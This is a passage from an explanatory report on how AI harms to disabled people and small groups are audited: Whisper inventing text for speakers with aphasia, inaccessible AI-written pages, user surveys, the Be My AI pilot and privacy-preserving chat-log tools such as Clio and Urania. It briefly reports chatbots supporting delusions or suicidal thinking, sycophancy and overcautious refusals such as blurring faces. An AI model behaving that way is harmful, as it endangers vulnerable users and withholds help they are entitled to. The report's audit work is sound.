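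Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they picked out segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more text than the speaker had said, then checked those by hand. They missed any invention that came out the same both times, so their count is probably too low.

Whisper's transcripts contained invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Among speakers matched on age, gender and other characteristics, the figures were 1.8% and 1.1%. If errors are independent, at 1.7% per segment, a patient who says 50 sentences has a 58% chance that Whisper will add something to at least one of them.

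The size of the gap depends on the unit. Speakers with aphasia said fewer words per segment but took about twice as long to say them. Based on the averages in the paper, Whisper added text about 1.4 times per thousand words for speakers with aphasia and about 0.8 times for the others. Per hour of audio the order reverses, with roughly 4 additions for speakers with aphasia and 5.6 for the others. Words are probably the better unit for a patient who has a certain amount to tell the doctor, but a clinic that records fixed ten-minute appointments might see no gap.

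In 38% of the affected transcripts, the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or a made-up health condition. When one speaker recalled how his wife had made him a doctor's appointment although he had told her nothing was wrong, Whisper added a passage about somebody's "handicap".

The researchers retested the 187 affected segments in December 2023, soon after OpenAI had updated Whisper. Only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't give the new overall rate, because an updated model can also invent text in segments where it previously didn't. The researchers found one such new failure in a sample of 250 segments from the whole collection. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so new failures could in principle have been as common as the old ones. Nobody seems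 to have published a rerun on a later version. The study counted only invented text and left misheard words to later work.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable invented text and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed.

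Whisper still invents text, and so do speech recognition models from other developers. Later tests mostly use recordings without speech, so any text a model produces is invented. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer models, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, produced text for 25–29% of such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3%. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), which tested several types of model on the speech of older Dutch adults, also found invented text among the worst errors. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Whisper is still the default open speech model, partly because it covers 99 languages.

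These percentages can't be compared with the 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, because those speakers' recordings contain speech as well as pauses. The percentages make it likely that newer models still invent text for people who pause a lot, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Web pages written by AI

Models also write much of the code for new websites. Auditors can check web pages against an accepted standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, so they don't need a comparison group. The guidelines specify, for example, how much contrast text needs and which labels a page must contain for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

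The GAAD Foundation, an accessibility organisation, runs AIMAC with the software company ServiceNow to test the accessibility of AI-written web pages. The foundation asks each model for pages in 28 categories, such as sports or government, without mentioning accessibility, and checks them with an automatic tool. Critical violations, such as a form field without a label, count five points each, and serious ones, such as poor contrast, count two. Repeats of the same violation count for less. In the January 2026 ranking of 37 models, GPT 5.2 Pro had the best score, 2.8, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the worst, 10.7.

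In *AIMAC*, a podcast episode about the project, McErlean and Devon had Jennison Asuncion, who is blind, try one of the pages with a screen reader. It read out "500000", "6.5" and "30 years" from a form on a property site, and Asuncion couldn't tell what the numbers stood for. They were presumably the price, interest rate and term of a mortgage.

Missing labels of this kind made up about 2.5% of all violations in the January results, while low contrast made up 83%. A total count of violations would therefore mostly reflect how well a model serves people with low vision, and would barely reflect whether a blind person can fill in the form. The foundation partly corrects for this by giving critical violations more weight, and acknowledges that an automatic check can't establish whether someone can use a page.

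A model that does badly on such a test may still do as well as people, or better. Suh et al. (2025) had two models rewrite parts of ten real web projects, and the models' code was often more accessible than the original.

### Who writes the questions and who judges the answers

An audit's results depend heavily on where its material comes from and who decides what counts as a failure.

| Audit | Material | Judge |
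|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | Questions from GPT-4o, which the researchers filtered | A language model, which the researchers checked against human grades |
| Dash and colleagues | Questions from GPT-4.1, which two people filtered | GPT-4.1, with a second model as a check |
| Halevy and colleagues | Items from existing tests | Five of the authors, some of them disabled |
| Phutane and colleagues | Real comments | 130 disabled people and 60 others |
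| Koenecke and colleagues | Recorded interviews | The researchers, with human transcripts |
| AIMAC | Prompts from a template | An automatic checker |

In the audit by Dash and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote the first draft of the questions, answered them, graded the answers and ranked first. That ranking may well be right, and the second judge's grades agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, but it would be better to use a judge that isn't one of the models being tested.

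Panda and colleagues checked their judge on 1,200 answers, and its grades closely matched human ones. That only helps if the humans know what a good answer is. In one analysis, the researchers list text-to-speech software as a poor recommendation for people with speech impairments, but in another, they give models a list of suitable tools for the same people that includes text-to-speech apps. Such an app lets someone who can type but can't speak have their words read aloud, but it may be useless to someone with aphasia who also struggles to type. "Speech impairments" is too broad a category for a single right answer, and treating it as one group can hide the needs of a smaller group within it, just as averaging can.

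The prompts may not resemble real use either. One question in *AccessEval* asks how to start a podcast "as a creator with Genetic and Developmental Disorders", wording few people would use about themselves. A real user might name a specific condition, mention it ten messages into a conversation or never mention it. The audit used only single questions, so it can't show how a model handles any of this. It also can't measure what share of real conversations go wrong, because its 48% figure comes from constructed pairs.

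Paired prompts cannot reveal harm to a group that nobody has named, because someone has to write the group's name into the prompt. Audits that use real material are slightly better at finding such harm. Koenecke and colleagues set out to study aphasia, but 95 of the 187 segments for which Whisper invented text came from the control group.

### Whether audits lead to repairs

Whisper improved between May and December 2023, but probably not because of the audit. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the improvement to an update in late November, and their paper didn't come out until 2024. They may have told OpenAI about their findings earlier, but they don't report doing so.

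AIMAC's makers hope that developers will compete to rank well. On the podcast, Devon said that one big model company was looking at the results very closely, but he didn't describe any fixes that followed. Later results are mixed. In AIMAC's *Science* category, which includes newer models, GPT 5.4 produced a page with no violations that counted towards its score, while the more expensive GPT 5.4 Pro scored 4.5. Google's previous flagship had come last in January. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 13.5 in this category, where the average was 7.1. These scores are weak evidence either way because each comes from a single page.

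Models can write accessible web pages, but they usually don't unless the prompt asks for accessibility. In Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report*, only 12% of pages passed an automatic check when the prompt didn't mention it. Basic instructions raised the pass rate by up to 48.5 percentage points, and a longer set of guidance, called a skill, raised it by up to 88. Fairchild, in *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, reports that newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, still fail by default. A deployer can fix the problem with a page of instructions, but deployers who don't know about it will keep publishing inaccessible pages until a developer changes the default.

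Outsiders can repair a model themselves only if its developer has published it rather than keeping it on its own servers. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the internal signals of Whisper large-v3 while it processed audio. The model had invented text for 87% of recordings without speech, and the adjustment cut this to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes retraining Whisper on recordings of people, some of whom had had a stroke, taking a test in which they named things. A medium-sized Whisper model without this retraining missed the right word 286 times in the patients' recordings, and the best retrained models missed it 39 times.

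A fix for one group can also harm another. The simplest way to stop a model from inventing text during silence is to remove the silence first, with a program that detects speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on whispered speech, and a version of Whisper with such a detector left out 39% of the words. Some commercial systems left out 26–32%, although all of the systems did well on normal speech. For one of these commercial systems, a Qwen model, relaxing the detector's settings reduced the share of missing words from 32% to 6%. People whose illness has left them with a weak voice might lose words in the same way, and an audit that included only speakers with aphasia could easily miss this problem.

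## What disabled people report in surveys and consultations

Audits mostly test for harms that researchers have already thought of. Surveys and consultations can uncover others because disabled people describe what has gone wrong in their own use of AI, though they can only report the errors they notice.

### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled adults in the United States, conducted for the American Foundation for the Blind with funding from the Ford Foundation. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions. Participants could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language between July and October 2025. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include Siri and automatic captions, so not every harm it found involves a general-purpose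 model.

Participants were asked whether a mistake by any of three kinds of tool had ever hurt them or made their lives harder. The percentages below are estimates based on the share of each group that used the tool.

| Tool | Disabled users who described harm | Nondisabled users who described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 121 (about 13%) | 76 (about 13%) |
| Captions | 72 (about 16%) | 15 (about 6%) |
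| Image descriptions | 91 (about 19%) | 15 (about 9%) |

These figures don't show that the tools make more mistakes for disabled people. A wrong caption will do more harm to someone who depends on captions than to someone who can also hear the speaker. One participant's captions gave the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another participant asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day".

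Although the rates for voice assistants were equal, participants with speech disabilities and deaf participants had particular trouble making themselves understood. One participant who stutters explained that the system treats a long pause as the end of the command and gets the command wrong. Whisper's transcripts are also more likely to contain invented text when the speech has long pauses, so developers of any speech product have good reason to test how it handles them.

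The survey also asked about automated job tests and interviews, which 197 participants had taken. Among these, 10.4% of disabled participants didn't have enough time, compared with 4.9% of nondisabled participants. 7.4% had to change something on their computer, compared with 1.7%, and 15.4% had some other trouble, compared with 4.9%. Only 61 nondisabled participants had taken such a test or interview, so the first two differences could be due to chance, and the third is borderline.

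One blind job applicant reported having to close their screen reader for an English test and hiring a friend to click the buttons. Another used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a reasoning test, but the descriptions kept changing. The applicant thought this might be why they didn't get the job, but the employer presumably saw only a poor score.

About 9% of disabled and 7% of nondisabled participants had used AI as a therapist or for mental health support, some of them with general-purpose chatbots. Among those who had also seen a human therapist, 43% found the AI less helpful and 29% more helpful. Four participants raised safety problems, including AI giving diet advice to someone with an eating disorder and supporting delusions or suicidal thinking. Four reports from roughly 140 users are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens. The survey may also miss cases, because someone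 whose delusions a chatbot supports may consider the conversation helpful, and a person in crisis is unlikely to fill in a survey.

### Whether blind users can spot errors

Disabled users of image descriptions were more likely than nondisabled users to call them "mostly accurate" (56.3% compared with 46.4%), but disabled users of captions were less likely to say the same of captions (50.5% compared with 58.5%). Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people detect errors more easily in captions than in image descriptions. This seems plausible, because a blind person can't compare a description with the picture, while a garbled caption often looks wrong even to someone who can't hear.

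The survey is weak evidence for this explanation. Gaps of eight to ten percentage points are only slightly larger than chance might produce in groups of this size. The comparison also combines all disabilities. About 460 disabled participants used captions, but the whole survey included only 88 deaf or hard-of-hearing people, so most of the disabled caption users could presumably hear the audio. At least a fifth of the disabled people who used image descriptions did not have low vision or blindness.

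More direct tests support the explanation better. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts to questions about photos. Blind raters found all three sources plausible, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the photos marked Gemini down because some of its answers were wrong. The two groups answered slightly different questions, since blind raters judged how likely an answer was to be correct and sighted raters judged whether it was correct.

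Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, gave 15 blind people AI descriptions of deliberately difficult images and asked them to point out unreliable claims. With a single description, participants flagged 0.53 claims on average and rated its reliability 5.78 out of 7. With a tool that compared nine descriptions from three models and highlighted the disagreements, they flagged 2.62 claims and rated reliability 3.93. Some of the increase in flagged claims is because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. Still, the lower rating suggests that people trust a single description partly because they have nothing to compare it with.

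The best evidence from everyday life is a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used a GPT-4o-based app that briefly described their photos and answered questions about them. On average they rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. When the researchers compared the app's answers with the photos, they found that it had given wholly or partly wrong answers to 22.2% of the questions that the photos contained enough information to answer.

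Low ratings often came from people who had been able to check the app's answers. One participant asked the app whether some cheese had blue mould. It said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Another got the wrong seat number on a plane and discovered the mistake while boarding. Other errors were much harder to notice, such as giving a medication dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

There is also evidence that blind users' ratings reflect quality. In the diary study, 91.8% of the initial descriptions contained no invented details, so high ratings for descriptions were largely deserved. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez and Collins, 2024), an earlier study of a weaker app, reported much lower ratings. Its 16 blind and low-vision participants gave the app 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 2.43 out of 4 for trust.

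*Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes how blind people check AI tools for errors by using their other senses, asking sighted people, comparing several apps and trying a tool out where mistakes don't matter much. These methods catch only some errors. In an experiment cited in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), blind participants who used a program to identify packaged food noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts.

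Captions are harder to judge than the survey's explanation implies. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rated captions on clips from live television. Their ratings of the original broadcast captions correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 with three standard measures of error, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but their ratings of AI captions correlated at only 0.29 to 0.39. Thompson and colleagues treat the viewers' ratings as the standard and conclude that the measures are flawed. The correlations could also be lower because AI captions contain fluent mistakes, such as a wrong name, that viewers can't recognise.

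Blind users seem able to tell a good tool from a bad one, but they miss many individual errors. The models in these studies are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a blind person still can't check an answer against the photo.

### Errors that people can't report

The harm figures in the survey therefore leave out errors that nobody noticed. The participant with the skin medication spotted the mistake because creams are not chewed. If the tool had given a believable but wrong dose for a bottle of pills, the participant might have taken it without noticing an error to report. Self-reports will tend to underrepresent believable errors, which are often more dangerous than absurd ones.

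This also makes it hard to tell whether a model is improving. Complaints may fall because the model makes fewer errors or because the remaining ones are harder to spot. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) recommends separately assessing whether an answer seems helpful, whether it is correct and how easily the user can check it. A satisfaction survey mostly measures whether answers seem helpful.

Sometimes people haven't seen an AI system's output or don't know whether one was used. The man with aphasia in the invented case knows what he said, but he hasn't seen the note. In the foundation's survey, 27.7% of disabled participants had recently had a doctor or insurer refuse to provide or pay for a treatment, compared with 10.8% of nondisabled participants. Nearly half of the disabled participants who were refused suspected that AI was involved, but they had no way to find out.

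### The survey's own small groups

The survey included 368 blind and low-vision people, more than a fifth of the sample. This form of oversampling makes it possible to report separate results for them. But only 31 participants had a speech disability and 9 had an intellectual disability. If half of the 31 reported a problem, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. If none of the 9 reported one, the true rate could still be as high as 28%.

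The number of participants is even smaller for any particular tool. If people with speech disabilities used AI for mental health support as often as other disabled participants, about three of the 31 did so. The survey provides individual accounts from these people, such as the one about stuttering, but it can't measure how common their problems are.

It also left out people who don't use AI, including those who gave up on it because it didn't work for them. Their absence makes the tools look better, as it does when users leave in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues. The people who took part were unusually well placed to cope with bad tools, since 84% had a job and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. Patients and job applicants were also ineligible if their only contact with AI was through somebody else's software.

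### Three smaller consultations

Consultations can reach some people whom general surveys miss. In June 2026 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade association for technology companies, published *AI and Accessibility*, which combines findings from three disability organisations. Access Living conducted interviews, Disability Belongs conducted interviews and a paid survey of 406 people, and CommunicationFIRST held focus groups.

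CommunicationFIRST spoke to people who rely on augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak the words a user types or selects. It paid each participant $150 and let them contribute at their own pace, which helps people who need longer to compose an answer. Several participants praised AI word prediction for making them faster, but one warned that the edits AI grammar tools suggest "can change what you are really trying to say".

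An audit could easily miss this harm because the edited sentence may be good English. The AAC user can recognise it at once because they know what they meant, but the listener usually can't. So self-report is probably the best way to find these errors, provided the user can see the edit before the device speaks it.

In Access Living's interviews, a deaf business owner objected that AI systems default to terms such as "hearing impaired", which he considers inaccurate and offensive. This is a representational harm as Shelby and colleagues define it. A blind interviewee wanted her smart glasses to warn her about snow and ice on the street. Users may not discover that such a warning is missing until they slip.

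Disability Belongs focused on cognitive and intellectual disabilities. Participants who relied on captions for meetings often found mistakes in them, and one complained that speech-to-text misses words when people speak too fast or too slowly. Many participants didn't know which of their programs contained AI, often because companies had added it in an update. Someone who doesn't know that a feature uses AI is unlikely to report its failure as an AI problem.

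These findings can help developers decide what to investigate, but they provide little information about how common the problems are. CTA mostly describes the results of its 406-person survey with words like "many" and "most". The cognitive disabilities that participants named most often were ADHD, autism and dyslexia, and CTA gives no separate results for people with intellectual disabilities. CTA also acknowledges that the interviewees were mostly employed, well connected and already using AI. To follow up a complaint, a developer would usually first have to find out which model was involved.

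### Testing with OpenAI and Be My Eyes

A test partnership avoids that last problem, because the developer knows which model people are using and can change it before release. The best-documented example is OpenAI's work with Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Together they built Be My AI, which describes users' photos using GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images.

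According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, testing of Be My AI began in early February with a small group of employees. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes' launch notice later that month, *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023), reports over 19,000 testers.

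The testers found that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence. For one tester, it described a menu item that didn't exist. OpenAI reports that such errors became rarer and less severe during the test, and that testers noticed better text recognition and more detailed descriptions. But it gives no error rates for the pilot, and testers who can't see the photos can't easily judge whether the model invents details less often. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. It also let them switch to a sighted volunteer, who could check the model's answers.

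Testers could much more easily notice what the model refused to do. Many wanted descriptions of people's faces, but the test version often blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions for privacy reasons. OpenAI responded by designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe faces without identifying people by name. The later diary study found that GPT-4o still handled such requests inconsistently. It refused one participant's questions about gender and eye colour but described other participants' appearance. That study used its own app, so Be My AI may have behaved differently.

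Testers got some explanation of what happened to their feedback. *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (Be My Eyes, 2023) explained to users why faces were missing and acknowledged their frustration. OpenAI's account of the pilot doesn't mention paying testers or systematically reporting back to them. Academic studies usually pay participants. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave each participant $100, and Chen and colleagues paid $30 an hour. An unpaid test may attract mainly enthusiasts with time to spare.

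The partnership also depended on an unusual advantage, since Be My Eyes already had 500,000 blind and low-vision users. Such users would make up a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic, but they were the app's main audience. People with aphasia may have no comparable app, so a developer would probably have to recruit them through clinics or charities.

A continuing panel could also find errors that its members can't notice. Blind members could contribute photos and questions, sighted people could write down the correct answers, and the developer could test every new model on the whole set. But the most important photos are often private. When Silverman and colleagues asked about reading sensitive information, 60% of blind and low-vision users of image descriptions preferred AI to a human reader if the tool didn't save or share the images, but only 16% did if it shared them with a technology company.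 A panel might therefore collect many photos of everyday items such as cereal boxes but very few of sensitive ones such as prescriptions.

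## What developers can learn from their own chat logs

A developer that runs its own chatbot can see how people use it without recruiting anyone. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so even a group that made up 0.01% of them would number more than 90,000. The developer can also act on what it finds by retraining the model. But nobody can read that many conversations, many of them are private, and most don't reveal who is typing.

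### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses to find patterns in millions of conversations without anyone reading them.

Suppose a woman with aphasia gives Claude notes for a message to her landlord. She wants to stay in her flat, but Claude misreads the notes and writes that she is moving out. She corrects Claude twice, then gives up. Clio would process her conversation in five steps.

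1. **Extract attributes.** A small version of Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to write at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. Here it might answer, "The task is to write a message to a landlord."
2. **Cluster.** Software groups similar answers together, much as slice discovery does with test items. The woman's conversation joins other messages to landlords.
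3. **Drop small clusters.** The software removes any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. These minimums are the *aggregation thresholds*.
4. **Summarise.** A larger version of Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, such as "Draft messages to landlords". It also sorts the clusters under broader headings.
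5. **Check for private content.** Claude reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Analysts then explore the surviving clusters on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a developer can afford to do this often. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic out of 20. Each topic had nearly a thousand conversations, so the test is little evidence of how well Clio handles rare topics.

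### How small groups disappear

In the example, the first step loses the failure because the answer mentions neither the aphasia nor the wrong message. This will happen often, because members of a small group mostly use a chatbot for the same things as everyone else, and sorting by task scatters them among thousands of clusters. An analyst could instead ask, "Did the assistant misunderstand the user, and if so, why?" The answer would then include the missing information if the conversation contained it, even if nobody had thought of aphasia beforehand.

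The failures would then have to meet the thresholds. Suppose a group accounts for one conversation in a thousand and the model fails it in 10% of those, or one conversation in 10,000 overall. Tamkin and colleagues don't give Clio's minimum, but suppose it is 50 conversations. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 of these failures, too few for a cluster. A sample of a million would contain about 100, which would be enough if the software put at least 50 of them in the same cluster and those came from enough different accounts.

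The check for private content can also remove clusters about small groups. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a small number of people, such as the residents of a 100-person village. The checking model scores each description from 1 to 5, and a description needs at least a 3 to pass, which is the score for details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. A cluster about the pupils of a particular school for the deaf could therefore not pass, although one about people with aphasia could. The model that extracts the attributes is also instructed to omit all proper nouns. Taken literally, this would exclude "Down syndrome" and "Welsh".

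Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns" and can't prove that a pattern is absent. They keep the number of clusters secret because it could reveal how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. A harm that produces as few conversations as that abuse could also go unnoticed.

Clio is more useful for groups that are large or easy to recognise from the text, such as speakers of a particular language. For example, it showed that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about care for the elderly. Its map can also show how often Claude refuses requests in each cluster, so an analyst could check whether refusals are more common in clusters where most conversations are in one language. Clio doesn't support comparisons by place.

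### Safety investigations

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the thresholds and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can then see even small clusters and trace them to individual accounts.

The published examples mostly concern misuse. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, another set of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and people reselling access to Claude. One exception is a check that found Anthropic's safety filters had wrongly flagged users who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information.

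Anthropic could presumably search for badly served users in the same way. Clio can already rate how concerning a conversation is on a five-point scale, where possible self-harm is a 4. The main argument against such searches is privacy. Investigators have to identify a spammer's account to close it, but someone who has told a chatbot about a disability or a breakdown has good reason not to want staff to look them up. The thresholds that hide such users often also protect them. As a compromise, Anthropic could let a few reviewers see small clusters but not the accounts behind them, although the text alone can sometimes identify its author.

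*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that systems like Clio can leak private information even with the usual safeguards.

### Urania and the cost of noise

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a similar tool from Google that offers a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any possible result, the tool must satisfy

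Pr(result from *x*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from *x*′) + δ

where δ is zero or close to it and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Nobody who sees the results can then learn much about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

Urania does this by adding random noise at several points, first when it calculates the centres of the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each one. If the noisy count is below a threshold, it skips the cluster. For each of the other clusters, it samples conversations, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania then adds noise to the number of times each keyword appears. A model writes the description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversations. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains that the purpose is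 to let through only keywords that several users have in common.

Noise distorts the descriptions of small clusters most because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the cluster's size. At the strongest privacy setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise on each keyword's count has a standard deviation of about 7. That barely changes a count of 500, but it could easily turn a count of 10 into 3 or 17. Among the roughly 200 keywords on the list, the largest increase from noise will typically be about 25. A cluster of 20 conversations could therefore get a description based on words that fit none of them.

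Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Of the topics found by a version without privacy protection, 72% still appeared at the weakest setting and 8% at the strongest. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but suspected that the method might systematically exclude some kinds of conversation.

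When another AI model compared the two versions' summaries, it rated the private ones better 62–70% of the time. Knop and Liu suggest that general, frequent keywords make a summary more concise and focused. That may help someone who wants to know what people generally use a chatbot for, but a developer looking for unusual failures needs the details that such a summary leaves out.

### What companies use these tools for now

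Google has since used Urania to study how people create and edit images with its Gemini chatbot. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, sorted 2.1 million conversations into roughly 800 clusters, averaging about 2,500 each. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and compared countries on a feature only when more than 100 conversations contained it. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes.

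Their privacy setting was very strict, with a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.04, or about 4%, and ten conversations together by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 49%. Someone reading the results would therefore have little basis for telling whether a particular failure had occurred in ten conversations or in none.

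Anthropic still uses Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, three outside research teams each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, with business customers' data left out. A Stanford team examined what work people delegate to Claude, an Oxford team examined how people feel while using it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time it saves programmers. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 coding sessions to find out whether people without programming experience can direct Claude through complex work. These are all broad questions about use, and none of the projects set out to find groups that Claude serves badly.

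Anthropic plans to tighten its rules for small groups by raising the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). It already merges some clusters that are too small and drops others, and it suppresses small overlaps between categories. In one of the appendix's examples, a report on 100 conversations lists low user frustration in 70% of them and medium frustration in 29%. The report omits the remaining conversation, in which the user was highly frustrated, so readers can work out that it exists but not what went wrong in it.

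Anthropic also treats it as a privacy harm if the results reveal something about the members of a small, identifiable group, such as a local religious congregation. The more sensitive the subject, the larger the group must be. A cluster of twenty people who like swimming would be much less of a concern than a cluster of twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship. This makes sense as a privacy rule, but it makes many harms to small groups harder to report, because they involve sensitive subjects such as illness.

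Even when a cluster about a harm remains, it doesn't show how common the harm is. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic advises researchers who want to know how often something happens to sort conversations into fixed categories.

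Defining the categories first also helps a developer check whether a harm became rarer after a repair. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that conversations about the same thing may end up in different clusters, and that the clusters found in one analysis may not match those in the next. A developer therefore can't use clusters for this check. Razeghi instead chooses a list of concepts in advance, measures how much of the text concerns each one, and adds noise only to the totals.

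Google does something similar with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a model on secure hardware answers preset questions about transcripts from consenting users. The system releases only totals with random noise added. Google uses it to count what people record, but it could also grade the accuracy of Recorder's summaries or check whether users seem frustrated. Noise distorts a simple count less than a search for clusters, but a count requires someone to think of the question first. At Google's setting, the noise could be as small as one or two users if each user counts only once.

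### Searching for people in crisis

OpenAI has published the best-known search of this kind. The problem was already known, because users had described delusions that developed in conversations with chatbots, as in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company defined the kinds of harm it was looking for, measured them using real conversations and tests, and had outside experts review the definitions. It then trained the model to respond better and measured again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's.

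OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

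OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates. If the shares were unchanged, the two groups would have included about 630,000 and 1.35 million of its 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The numbers over a year would be higher, since different people are in crisis in different weeks.

These estimates count people who show signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. They also miss anyone whose messages show no such signs, including many people like the vulnerable users in the study by Kempermann and colleagues. A search across several conversations might find more of these people. OpenAI has since reported that ChatGPT is better at recognising danger that emerges gradually, within one conversation or over several.

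### Why most alarms can be false

When a condition is rare, most of the people a classifier flags won't have it, even if the classifier is very accurate. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It estimates that the same proportion of messages, 0.01%, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Suppose a classifier checks 10 million messages, and 1 in 10,000 of them shows such signs. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of other messages it does not flag, is 99.9%.

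| | Real cases | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 |

The classifier flags 10,899 messages, but only 900 are real cases, so a reviewer would have to read about twelve flagged messages to find one real case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team assigned to review ChatGPT messages couldn't keep up.

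The false alarms also distort estimates of how common the condition is. Counting every flagged message would give 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. A developer that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this with

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the formula gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is the correct 0.01%. But if the false-alarm rate is 0.11% and the developer believes it is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.021%, about double the true share. Reviewers would have to check about 380,000 ordinary messages to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

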